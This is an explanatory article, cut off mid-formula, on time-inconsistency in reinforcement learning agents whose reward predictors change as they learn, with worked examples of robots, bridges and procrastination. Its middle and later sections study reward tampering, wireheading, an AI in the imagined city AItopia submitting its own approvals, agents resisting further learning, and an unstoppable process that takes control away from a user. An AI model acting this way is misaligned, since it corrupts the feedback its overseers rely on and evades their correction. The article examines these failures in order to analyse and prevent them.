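# Time-inconsistency in agents whose reward function changes as they learn

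## Reward functions, reward predictors and consistent plans

An agent is time-inconsistent when its later choices depart from the plan that was best by its own earlier evaluation, even though nothing unforeseen has happened in the world. Economists have studied this since the 1950s, often in people who plan to save money and then spend it. It also occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some of these programs begin with only an estimate of what they should pursue, and people correct the estimate while the program is running. If the program judges each plan by the latest estimate, a correction can change which plan is best. In the worst case, the program finishes nothing. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement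 Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) compares this to a man who keeps booking dentist appointments and cancelling them.

### The basic terms

The example in this section is a household robot that looks after a flat. The robot is the agent, which observes and chooses actions. The flat is its environment, and a state is a complete description of the flat at one moment, including where the dust lies and whether the laundry basket is full. At each time step, the robot performs one action, the flat changes to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the robot makes an observation. The robot's history is everything it has done and observed so far.

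*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a policy as a rule that assigns an action to every history the robot might meet. This is broader than the everyday word "plan" suggests, because a policy has branches, unlike a to-do list. For example, under one policy the robot loads the washing machine if the basket is full and vacuums the hallway if the basket is empty. Here, "plan" means the part of a policy that still lies ahead, including its branches.

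The reward function gives each state or history a number, and the agent tries to make the total of these numbers large. In a chess example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019), the reward is zero until the game ends, and then 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss. A chess program that considered only the reward for its next move would have almost nothing to guide its choice, and the same is true of a robot whose work is rewarded late, so both have to consider the total reward.

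Most agents do not weigh all the terms of that sum equally. Under exponential discounting, which computer scientists also call geometric, the weight of a reward shrinks by a fixed factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A plan is then worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the present step. Lattimore and Hutter mention two justifications. An agent with no final step could otherwise face infinite totals, which would leave it unable to compare plans. And γ can stand for the chance of surviving to the next step, so that an agent which "dies" with probability 1 − γ at each step, and cares about nothing afterwards, has reason to use exactly these weights.

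A reward function for good housework is hard to write down. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter therefore consider systems with a reward predictor, a component that estimates the intended reward function from data that people supply and updates the estimate as data arrive. Language model researchers call this component a reward model. The data may be demonstrations, or statements that one outcome is better than another. For instance, the robot's owner might compare photographs of two rooms, and after each answer the predictor would change the points it assigns to the hallway or the laundry. The predictor is often a separate module, so engineers can combine it with almost any reinforcement learning program.

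A current-reward agent scores all future outcomes with the reward function it has now. The score doesn't depend on data that the predictor may receive later. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is an advantage for safety, because the agent has no direct incentive to falsify those data.

### Why the rest of an optimal plan stays optimal

Suppose the robot has three steps before its owner comes home. At step 1 it always cleans the kitchen floor, which earns 3 points. At step 2 it can vacuum the hallway for 4 points, which leaves it nothing useful to do at step 3. Or it can load the washing machine at step 2 for no points and hang up the clean laundry at step 3 for 10. Let γ be one half.

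At step 1 the laundry plan is worth 3 + 0 + 10/4 = 5.5 and the hallway plan is worth 3 + 4/2 = 5, so the robot chooses the laundry plan and cleans the kitchen floor. At step 2 it recalculates. It no longer counts the 3 points for the kitchen, the laundry is now one step away and worth 10/2 = 5, and the hallway is worth 4, so the robot still prefers the laundry. Moving from step 1 to step 2 doubles the value of what remains of each plan, from 2.5 to 5 for the laundry and from 2 to 4 for the hallway, so it cannot change which plan is worth more.

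The general argument is similar. With exponential discounting, the value of a plan at step 1 equals the first reward plus γ times the value that the rest of the plan will have at step 2. If some other continuation were better at step 2, the robot could have included it in its plan at step 1, which would have raised the plan's value by γ times the difference. The original plan would then not have been the best, which contradicts the assumption that it was. The argument also holds when outcomes are random, because the value at step 1 includes the value of every branch, weighted by its probability, and a better continuation in any branch that can occur would have raised the total.

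The argument holds only if the numbers in the reward function stay the same between step 1 and step 2, and the weight of step 3 relative to step 2 doesn't change as time passes. The economist Strotz (1955) illustrated the second condition in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years has not changed. Strotz proved that when the weight depends only on how far away a date is, only a constant discount rate (which he called the "harmony case") guarantees this.

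With other weights, the robot can abandon its plan. Suppose a reward counts in full now, a third as much one step ahead and a fifth as much two steps ahead. These weights follow a hyperbola, a shape some experimental studies have proposed for human choices. At step 1 the laundry plan is worth 3 + 10/5 = 5 and the hallway plan 3 + 4/3, or about 4.3, so the robot again chooses the laundry. At step 2 the hallway is worth 4 and the laundry only 10/3, or about 3.3. The robot therefore vacuums the hallway instead, although nothing in the flat has changed and every expectation has come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a human counterpart, a person who wants to save for a decent retirement but, as each chance to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence first.

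An agent is time-inconsistent if the policy that is optimal by its evaluation at an early step and the policy that is optimal by its evaluation at a later step prescribe different actions for the same history. The difference does not count if it is only an arbitrary choice between equally good actions.

### Learning a fact and changing an evaluation

An agent can abandon an errand without being time-inconsistent. If the robot again discounts exponentially, it might finish the kitchen, find the laundry basket empty and vacuum the hallway instead. It is still following its original plan, though an observer would say the plan had changed, because its policy always prescribed vacuuming the hallway if the basket was empty.

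Suppose now that the basket is full, but that during step 1 the owner sends an answer from her phone that leads the reward predictor to raise the hallway from 4 points to 6. The laundry is still worth 5, so at step 2 a current-reward robot vacuums the hallway. An observer sees the same behavior as when the basket was empty, but the two cases differ in what the earlier policy prescribed. That policy had a branch for the owner's answer too, since the robot could have expected it. But the robot scored the branch with its step 1 reward function, in which the hallway earned 4 points, so the policy prescribed the laundry there as well. For the same history, the old policy prescribes the laundry and the new policy prescribes the hallway. The robot is time-inconsistent solely because it now evaluates the same outcomes differently.

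If the owner's answer had raised the hallway to only 4.5 points, the robot would have continued with the laundry. A change in the reward function makes an agent abandon its plan only when it changes which of the remaining courses of action scores highest.

Real systems rarely specify a policy for every possible history. They plan for the likely cases and replan when something else happens. This replanning does not indicate inconsistency if a complete policy, chosen at the start using the same scoring, would have included the new plan.

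Some changes of taste are also harmless because they are built into the reward function. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings running. The diner may well choose pizza on Monday and Chinese food on Tuesday, but both choices follow from one fixed rule that assigns numbers to whole histories. Strotz made a similar distinction using a glass of champagne on the 26th of September. If the drinker values it highly because that day is a birthday, its weight stays the same as the date approaches, so the plan is not disturbed. The weight would change as the date approached if it depended on how far off the day was.

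A designer can have the agent treat the owner's answer like any other fact, as evidence about a fixed reward function that the agent does not yet know. At step 1, such an agent would plan for the different things the owner might want, with a suitable response to each answer. Learning about rewards therefore does not by itself produce time-inconsistency. The current-reward agent is inconsistent because it evaluates future steps using its current estimate of the reward function, but when it reaches those steps it chooses actions using its updated estimate.

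Agents also differ in whether their plans allow for such changes. A change-ignoring agent plans as if its later selves will share its present reward function. The robot in the example is change-ignoring, so it sets out for the laundry without allowing for the chance that it will end up in the hallway. A change-foreseeing agent predicts how its later selves will choose and plans around them. It might lock the hallway door at step 1, or give up the laundry from the start and pick the best plan that it will actually carry out.

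### History of the idea

Strotz wrote about consumers, and deliberately left risk and uncertainty out of his model so that only the passing of time could cause a plan to be broken. He already described both kinds of planner. The "spendthrift" does not recognise the inconsistency, while the other planner does, and either binds himself in advance or chooses a plan that allows for his own later disobedience. Lattimore and Hutter brought the subject into reinforcement learning in 2011, and their longer treatment appeared as a preprint in 2013 and in a journal in 2014. They credited Strotz, allowed for chance in the environment, and let the discount weights change with the agent's age, but kept the rewards themselves fixed. Their agent may keep changing its plan "despite receiving no new information". In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter cited the 2014 article and applied the idea to the reward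 function. Training a reward predictor on one more item of data gives the agent a different function to optimise, so the policy that was optimal one step ago may no longer be optimal. The report's title page now refers readers to its successor, a paper on reward tampering by Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, first released in 2019 and revised up to 2021. The successor kept the argument but renamed the agents, so the same kind of agent has different names in the original papers.

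| Term used here | Economics | 2018 report | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward agent | no fixed term | agent with a stationary reward function | current-RF optimization | current-RF optimization |
| Change-ignoring agent | naive | self-corruption unaware | TI-unaware | TI-ignoring |
| Change-foreseeing agent | sophisticated | self-corruption aware | TI-aware | TI-considering |

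## The cancelled dentist appointment

Everitt and Hutter make the dentist comparison in their 2018 report, where they ask how to turn a reward predictor into a reward function. More data will arrive while the agent carries out its plan, so a designer has to decide which data the agent should use to score a possible future. The simplest choice is to use only the data already received. Everitt and Hutter call the result a stationary reward function, and an agent that maximises it is a current-reward agent.

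### Scoring the future with past data

The agent compares policies by simulating them. At step t, it simulates what would happen under a policy up to some later step k, and obtains a sequence of actions (a), observations (o) and items of training data (d). It scores the sequence with the formula

Rₜ(aod₁:ₖ) = RPₜ(ao₁:ₖ | d₁:ₜ₋₁)

On the left, Rₜ is the reward function at step t, and aod₁:ₖ stands for all the actions, observations and data from step 1 to step k, some of them past and the rest simulated. On the right, RPₜ is the reward predictor, ao₁:ₖ is the same sequence without the data, and d₁:ₜ₋₁ is the data that arrived before step t. The vertical bar means "given". The simulated data from step t onwards appears only on the left, so it doesn't affect the score. The agent adds up the scores for all future steps, weighted by the discount factor, and follows the policy with the highest expected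 total.

One step later, the formula is

Rₜ₊₁(aod₁:ₖ) = RPₜ₊₁(ao₁:ₖ | d₁:ₜ)

The predictor now has one more item of data, dₜ. The name "stationary" is therefore a little misleading, because the function stays the same only during one round of planning. Suppose the household robot's owner answers one question a day. On Monday morning, the robot plans the whole week using the answers it had by Sunday. On Tuesday morning, it replans the rest of the week with Monday's answer added, which may change the scores and therefore the best plan.

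### Why a designer would ignore future data

The usual way to train an agent with a reward predictor lets the agent gain by influencing its own feedback. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) write the reward at step i as M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁), where M is the reward model, Sᵢ is the state and the Ds are the feedback from earlier steps. If each step is a day, Friday's reward depends on the feedback from Monday to Thursday, which the agent's actions can affect. The agent can therefore earn a high reward on Friday by doing good housework, or by bringing about feedback that makes the model assign higher rewards.

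The 2018 report describes a hypothetical case of this in a city called AItopia. The city puts an AI system in charge of water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and the system learns what residents want from preferences they submit on a website. While testing improvements to the website, the system discovers that it can submit preferences itself. It soon approves everything it does, including its own approvals, and the residents' preferences count for less and less.

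Everitt and Hutter say that an agent has a direct incentive to corrupt its data if it prefers a policy because the resulting data mislead the predictor into giving high rewards. In one of their examples, the true reward is always below one half, and the predictor uses the last score it received. The agent can leave the data alone or insert a false score of 1 for the current history at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that takes future data into account values the first policy at no more than 5 and the second at 10.

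A stationary reward function removes this incentive, because the false scores would arrive after step t and the formula leaves them out. Everitt and Hutter prove this by comparing two policies that lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, and differ only in the data they produce. A change-ignoring agent with a stationary reward function values the two policies equally, because nothing in the total differs between them. The proof does not cover change-foreseeing agents, which may have reason to resist further learning because new data would alter their later choices.

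The same method protects the reward function itself. An agent that could rewrite the program that computes its reward could collect the maximum without doing any work, which researchers call wireheading. Everitt and colleagues describe "an elegant solution" in which the agent simulates the likely results of each policy and scores them with its current or initial reward function. The higher rewards from a rewritten function would then add nothing to the score of the plan that led to it.

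### Two bridges

An invented example, not from Everitt and Hutter, shows what an agent loses by ignoring future data. A person wants a bridge at either site A (probability 0.6) or site B (probability 0.4), and will say which after one step. The right bridge is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. Starting work at a site subtracts 4, and waiting one step subtracts 1. There is no discounting.

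Before the person answers, the predictor's best estimate is that a bridge at A is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and a bridge at B is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. A current-reward agent that ignores changes scores its three options as follows:

- Starting A is worth 6 − 4 = 2.
- Starting B is worth 4 − 4 = 0.
- Waiting is worth 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, because the agent assumes that it will still value A at 6 after the answer and will simply start A one step late.

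The agent therefore starts A. With probability 0.6, the person says "A", the agent finishes the bridge and its total is 10 − 4 = 6. With probability 0.4, the person says "B". The predictor now assigns 0 to A and 10 to B, so the agent abandons A, loses another 4 by starting B and ends with 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. Its average total is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4.

This agent is time-inconsistent by the definition in the previous section. In the history where it has started A and the person has said "B", finishing A is worth 6 under the step 1 scores and switching is worth 4 − 4 = 0, so the original policy prescribes finishing A. Under the step 2 scores, finishing A is worth 0 and switching is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so switching is better.

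The agent is right to switch policies after getting the answer, because switching turns a loss of 4 into a gain of 2. Its mistake was at step 1, when it estimated that starting A would earn 2 and waiting would earn 1. Starting A actually earns 4.4 on average, and waiting would have earned 5. Both estimates were too low because the agent did not foresee that it would use the answer. The error was larger for waiting, so the agent ranked the two options in the wrong order.

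*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives the same diagnosis in general terms. It calls time-inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. Its example is an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead. After each step, the agent considers a new step that its earlier plan left out, so it may change its plan. An agent that plans up to a fixed final step doesn't have this problem. The bridge agent also has a fixed final step, but it still plans badly because it doesn't use the person's answer in its scoring, even if its simulations contain it.

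### From one abandoned plan to endless cancellation

The bridge agent wastes some work before building the right bridge, but the man in Everitt and Hutter's example never gets to the dentist. He keeps making appointments because going seems useful "in the abstract", then cancels each one at the last moment because some other obligation seems more pressing. Everitt and Hutter offer this as the worst case of time-inconsistency, in which an agent never follows through on its plans.

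The bridge agent avoids this outcome only because the person answers once. Suppose instead that the person reversed the answer every time, just before the bridge was finished, and that the agent could not reuse abandoned work. The agent would have paid 8 after the first reversal and 12 after the second, which is more than the right bridge is worth. Each switch would still look correct when the agent made it, because the agent could not recover the money already spent, and it would expect to gain 10 − 4 = 6 by starting again at the other site and nothing by finishing the current bridge.

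The man will keep cancelling only if his evaluation shifts against the dentist between each booking and visit, by enough to make him cancel. It also has to shift back after each cancellation, or he would cancel once and never book again. If the shifts came at random, he would soon get to the dentist. With a 50% chance of cancelling each appointment, he would miss five in a row only once in 32 times.

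The formula for the stationary reward function implies that new data can change the best plan, but not that the data will count against a task whenever the task falls due. Everitt and Hutter's argument therefore shows that an agent could keep abandoning tasks forever, but something else must explain the regular timing in their example.

The man's behavior looks like what economists call present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin write in a working paper of evidence that people prefer well-being at an earlier moment over a later one more strongly as the earlier moment approaches. Suppose a dentist visit causes the man 4 units of discomfort on the day and later brings him 6 units of benefit from healthier teeth, and he gives everything after today half weight. A week ahead, both are halved, so the visit is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and he books it. On the day, the discomfort counts in full, so the visit is worth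 3 − 4 = −1 and he cancels. A visit next week is again worth 1, so he makes a new appointment. He can repeat this for years without learning anything new about teeth, dentists or his own wishes.

The published version of O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) analyses a person who must do an activity exactly once. Naive people, who do not foresee their future lack of self-control, put off activities with immediate drawbacks, and even a small bias can harm them severely. Sophisticated people, who do foresee it, procrastinate less on such tasks. The man who cancels his dentist appointment is naive in this sense because each time he books, he assumes he will keep the appointment, as a change-ignoring agent would.

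In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the economist Frank Schilbach tests for time-inconsistency by asking whether people drop their plans without new information or a change in circumstances. The man fails this test if his other obligations were ordinary ones he could have expected. If they were all real emergencies, he was unlucky, and his preferences may be consistent. The bridge agent passes because it received an answer before it changed course, but it is still inconsistent because its first plan called for a different response to that answer.

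The dentist example is therefore closer to the changing discount weights that Lattimore and Hutter studied. It shows the damage that constant replanning can do, but learning is not what makes the man change his plans. A reward predictor would have to receive rather special data to make an agent behave as he does.

### Data that keep a predictor shifting

With good data, a predictor's estimate should settle. Everitt and Hutter state that sufficiently rich data make it possible to infer what people really want even if some of the data are corrupt. The data have to be "decoupled", which means they also carry information about situations other than the present one. For example, an owner who compares photographs of two past days tells the robot about those days, whatever it is doing now, and the predictor can check such answers against each other. Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich the data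 must be. But if the estimate does settle, new data will change it less and less, until they no longer affect which plan is best.

Bayes' rule gives another reason to doubt that a good predictor would behave like the man. A predictor that uses the rule, and whose assumptions about how people produce the data are correct, cannot expect its own estimate to move in a particular direction. In the bridge example, the value of A after the answer will be 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to 6, the estimate before the answer. Similarly, a predictor that could foresee a drop in the value of the dentist on the day of every appointment would have lowered the value when the man made the booking. A regular swing of this kind requires either a predictor that handles its data badly or a target that keeps moving.

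Data from present-biased people could cause such a swing. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) is about inferring rewards from the behavior of people who discount in this way. It describes an agent that wants to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but would rather go home once it has bought the membership.

Suppose the man with the dentist appointment has a household robot that manages his calendar using scores he gives it. He scores each visit 7 a week ahead and 3 on the day, and he always scores his other obligations 4. Everitt and Hutter's examples use a lookup-table predictor that returns the most recent score it has for a given history. With this predictor, the robot would book every visit when the score is 7 and cancel it when the score drops to 3. A predictor that averaged his scores for visits would return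 5 on the day of the first appointment, which is still above 4, so the robot would send him to the dentist. Since the data are the same in both cases, the endless cancelling depends as much on how the predictor weighs old data against new as on the scores themselves.

Averaging is practical, but it does not establish which of the man's scores is right. The 2024 paper on discounting points out that when preferences are inconsistent over time, it is unclear what it means for one policy to be better than another. A designer who wants the predictor to converge must first choose a target, such as the man's opinion a week before the appointment or his opinion in the waiting room.

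A task can also provoke complaints every time the agent attempts it. An owner who works at home might value a clean hallway but give vacuuming a low score while the vacuum cleaner is running, because of the noise. If the predictor treats each complaint as a lasting objection to cleaning the hallway, and the owner's later remarks about the dust raise the score again, the robot will keep starting the hallway and never finish it. A predictor that could distinguish complaints about the noise from opinions of the result would avoid this problem.

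The robot may also get conflicting feedback from different people. In a 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter imagine a simple grid in which an agent carries rocks and diamonds to a goal area. It can learn what the user wants from an expert, whose feedback is correct, or from a fool, who is happy with anything. The reward model treats feedback from both as correct. If the user does not want rocks, the agent will bring rocks to the goal area after meeting the fool and should remove them after meeting the expert. An agent that kept meeting the two in turn could keep bringing and removing rocks indefinitely. Everitt and Hutter advise designers to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect. If the reward model uses only the latest feedback, this would make the reversals rarer but would not end them.

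A better predictor could help in all these cases, but even a perfect one would have to keep changing its predictions if the people themselves kept changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose reward functions change over time, partly because of what the AI system does, and compares several possible objectives for the system. If the system scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment, it will probably have an incentive to change the person into someone easier to please. If it scores everything by what the person wanted at the start, it will probably lock in those early wishes, and it may still have incentives to influence the person. A current-reward agent uses this second objective but resets it at every step to what the person wants then. It does not hold people to their original wishes forever, but it may have to drop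 its plan each time they change.

### Other drawbacks of the design

Besides its time-inconsistency, Everitt and Hutter also object to their own proposal because the agent will do things even if it can predict that people will correct it. In their example, the agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but the reward predictor has not yet received any data about this. The agent will probably carry out a plan to steal, because the plan scores well under its current reward function. It will stop only when people realise what it is doing and their feedback reaches the predictor. The agent may have foreseen this feedback in its simulations, but the formula gives it no weight. An agent that scored the plan with the updated predictor might never start stealing.

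Theft can sometimes be undone, but the 2019 paper describes a case in which the user corrects the reward function too late. An agent can launch a process for making diamonds that is very hard to stop, and its current reward rises with every diamond. It can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and that any more would do harm, but a change-ignoring agent launches the process anyway. After the millionth diamond, the user corrects the reward function, but neither the user nor the agent can stop the process. This is worse than the mistake with the bridges, where a wrong start carried a penalty of 4 and the agent could still build at the other site. Everitt and Hutter conclude that designers must prioritize training the reward model over the agent's search for better policies, so that the model always marks as undesirable any plan that would take effective control away from the user.

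The agent also has no incentive to learn more about what people want. Suppose the person in the bridge example will answer only if asked, and asking takes one step and reduces the reward by 1. The agent scores asking at 1, the same as waiting, and starts A without asking. In four cases out of ten, it builds the wrong bridge and never discovers the error.

Ignoring changes to the reward function also has drawbacks. The agent does not try to stop its designers from correcting its reward function, which is an advantage, but for the same reason it does not protect the function from hackers or accidents. If it builds helper agents to work on its goals, a later correction to the main agent may not reach the helpers, which would then keep pursuing the old goals.

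Finally, the design removes only the direct incentive to corrupt data, so the agent may still corrupt data by accident and then keep doing so. Everitt and Hutter describe an action that causes the next item of data to give the maximum score to repeating that action. The agent does not first take the action to get the false score, but once the score is part of the past data, the stationary reward function counts it like any other item. The agent may then repeat the action forever, and its plan, unlike the man's, stays the same from step to step. Decoupled data can help, for example if people have given the action a score of 0 in many situations before the agent tries it. But Everitt and Hutter add that one can always define a more damaging action that overwrites enough of the earlier data to start the loop again.

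## Rewards that are always planned for later

The man with the dentist appointment changes his mind only because his weighting of time shifts, not because he learns anything. Endless postponement is easiest to analyse in agents like him, because their weights follow a known formula and simple arithmetic is enough to predict what they will do at every step.

### Weights that change with age

Strotz's consumers weigh a reward only by how far away it is. Lattimore and Hutter also let the weights depend on the agent's age. If d(k, t) is the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at step t, a plan at age k is worth

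Vₖ = d(k, k)rₖ + d(k, k+1)rₖ₊₁ + d(k, k+2)rₖ₊₂ + …

This allows for people who plan only a few months ahead as children and think about retirement as adults, and for programs that become more far-sighted as they run. A designer might want such a program because an agent that looks further ahead has more reason to explore.

Under hyperbolic discounting, d(k, t) = 1/(1 + κ(t − k)). A smaller κ makes the agent more far-sighted. The household robot that gave up its laundry had κ = 2, which gives the weights 1, 1/3 and 1/5. In the 2011 version of their paper, Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.2 per day does the same. Thirty days ahead, it values the $110 at 15.3 and the $100 at 14.3. On the day the $100 is available, it values the $100 at 100 and the $110 at 91.7.

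### An agent that never collects

In Lattimore and Hutter's example of very poor behavior, an agent can collect only one reward. At each step it either takes the reward on offer or receives nothing and moves to the next step. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on without end.

Suppose the agent gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At step 1, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, and moves on, intending to take the 2/3. At step 2, it gives weight to the 3/4 available at step 3, so it moves on again. A slightly larger reward is always one step away, so the agent never takes any reward, although stopping at any step would have earned it one.

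An agent with exponential discounting also waits, but not for long. If γ = 0.9, the first four rewards are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 at step 1. The agent plans to take the third reward and does so at step 3, because 3/4 is more than the discounted value of the next reward, 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

The short-sighted agent postpones forever only because waiting always looks better, however slightly. Its short window alone would not cause this. If the agent gave the next step a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, it would make the same comparison at step 3 and take the reward. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for games such as chess often use the same kind of window, searching a fixed number of moves ahead, and that serious inconsistency seems rare in them. They presume that few games have rewards arranged in this way.

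### Which weights are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for every step t from k onwards.

The agent may scale all its weights up or down by the same factor as it ages, since this never changes which plan is worth most. But the weight of one future step relative to another must never change.

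They show that the relative weights must stay fixed by constructing a choice on which any agent whose relative weights change will reverse its preference. For example, the robot with weights 1, 1/3 and 1/5 weights step 3 at 3/5 of step 2 when it is at step 1, but at only 1/3 when it reaches step 2. Suppose it can have a reward of 7/15, halfway between these ratios, at step 2 or a reward of 1 at step 3. At step 1 it prefers to wait, since 1/5 is more than 7/15 × 1/3, or about 0.16. At step 2 it prefers the smaller reward, since 7/15 is more than 1/3. A designer can construct such a choice whenever the relative weight of two steps changes.

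| Discounting | Weight at age k of a reward at step t | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon | 1 if t is fewer than H steps away, otherwise 0 | no |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t comes before a fixed date m, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | no |
| Exponential | γᵗ | yes |
| Power | 1/tᵖ, with p greater than 1 | yes |

A constant horizon moves forward with the agent, while a fixed lifetime always ends on the same date. If the lifetime ended after step 10, the agent in the example would wait until step 10 and take 10/11. Under power discounting, the agent becomes more patient with age. If p = 2, a new agent gives step 2 a quarter of the weight of step 1, but at age 10 it gives step 11 about 83% of the weight of step 10. It still never drops a plan, because each step's weight depends on its date and not on how far away it is. Strotz's proof does not rule this out,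 because it covers only weights that depend on distance alone.

Small departures from consistency do limited damage. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent loses at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next, as evaluated at step 1. The sum stops once the remaining rewards no longer matter to that evaluation. The bound for the short-sighted agent is 2, and its actual loss is the 2/3 it had planned to collect. Rounding errors in exponential weights, or ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant step, therefore cannot cause a comparable failure. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss comes very close to the bound.

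### Work, play and two discount rates

An agent can have inconsistent weights even if its designer used exponential discounting throughout. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives an example he calls the Procrastinator's Peril. Every day an agent either works or plays. A day of play earns 0.5 towards the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5 because the agent cares much less about future fun than present fun. A day of work earns 0.3 towards the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9 because the benefits of work come late anyway. The agent adds the two objectives together.

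| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. The agent plays, but the next morning the same table applies, so it plays again. It ends up following the first plan, which is the worst of the four. This happens because play today is worth 0.5 and work today 0.3, while seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth only 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27. The gap in favour of work is even wider for the day after. So the agent always prefers to play today and work on every later day.

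Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, to stay the same as time passes, and to rank two plans equally whenever they are equally good under every objective. He also requires the method to work for any set of objectives and to ignore none of them. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every situation. Consistency over time also requires the combined value to have a single discount factor for each action in each state.

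These requirements conflict when the objectives have different discount factors. Suppose two plans are equally good for work but not for play. Delaying both by a day multiplies the difference between them by play's discount factor, 0.5, so the combined discount factor must also be 0.5. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, the same reasoning gives a combined factor of 0.9, which contradicts the first result. The conflict disappears if all the objectives share one discount factor.

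Pitis avoids this problem by letting the weights of the objectives depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor. On the second day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent goes to work as planned. Its reward is now "non-Markovian", which means that the reward for an action depends on the past as well as the present state. The agent needs to store one extra number per objective. In this example the discount factors never vary, so the agent only has to count the days. The method works here for the same reason a fixed lifetime does, because the weights depend on the date.

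The disadvantage is that the first day's evaluation determines everything that follows. Pitis considers this hard to defend when an agent serves people over a long time, because the present generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences. He proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", which at each step mixes the accumulated weights with fresh ones, giving the accumulated weights a share η between 0 and 1.

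He tests it on an agent whose taste changes over the first ten steps, from constant play to a day of play every ten steps. With η = 0, the agent plays for five steps before settling into the new rhythm, and its behavior is worth 2.635 by the first day's evaluation. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.105. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth the full 3.20, but the new taste never has an effect. A moderately high η preserves nearly all the value of the original plan and still lets the agent respond to a lasting change.

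### Agents that know their weights will shift

All the agents so far are change-ignoring, except those with consistent weights. Lattimore and Hutter also ask what an agent should do if it knows its weights will shift. It might bind itself, like a recovering alcoholic who pours away his alcohol in the morning because he knows he will be short-sighted in the evening. More generally, they treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, who controls one action and evaluates the outcome with that step's weights.

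In their example, an agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or a reward of 1 at step 1 and go on. If it goes on, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1 its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the options are worth:

- 2 × 4 = 8 for taking the 4 at once
- 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 for going on and taking the 3 at step 2
- 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 for going on to the end.

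A change-ignoring agent continues, aiming for the 9. But at step 2 its weights for steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1, so taking the 3 is worth 9 and continuing is worth 3 + 3 = 6. It takes the 3 and ends up with 5. A change-foreseeing agent works backwards from the last choice, finds that it would not get the 9, and takes the 4 immediately for a value of 8.

A policy found in this way is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that after any history, the agent cannot do better by its current evaluation if it changes only its next action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists for any weights, provided that the number of possible actions and observations is finite and distant rewards eventually stop mattering.

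There may be more than one equilibrium. In the example of the agent that never collects, one equilibrium is to take the reward at any odd step and another is to take it at any even step. Under the even rule, the agent can wait at step 1 because it knows it will take the 2/3 at step 2. It takes the reward at step 2 because it knows it would pass at step 3, and the next chance after that lies outside its window. The odd rule is just as stable but earns only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1 could choose the better rule, since it moves first, but they regard the ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights and avoid the situation.

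A change-foreseeing agent can also react to options that it would never take. If the 3 at step 2 in the game above were only a 1, the agent would no longer be tempted to stop there, so at step 1 it would go on to the end for the 9. In the original game, the 3 keeps the agent from this best plan, even though the agent does not want to collect the 3 at step 1. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this pair of games to prove that no single set of fixed weights can reproduce the behavior of such an agent.

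### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Economists have a simpler model of shifting weights. A person with present bias values a stream of good and bad experiences u at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

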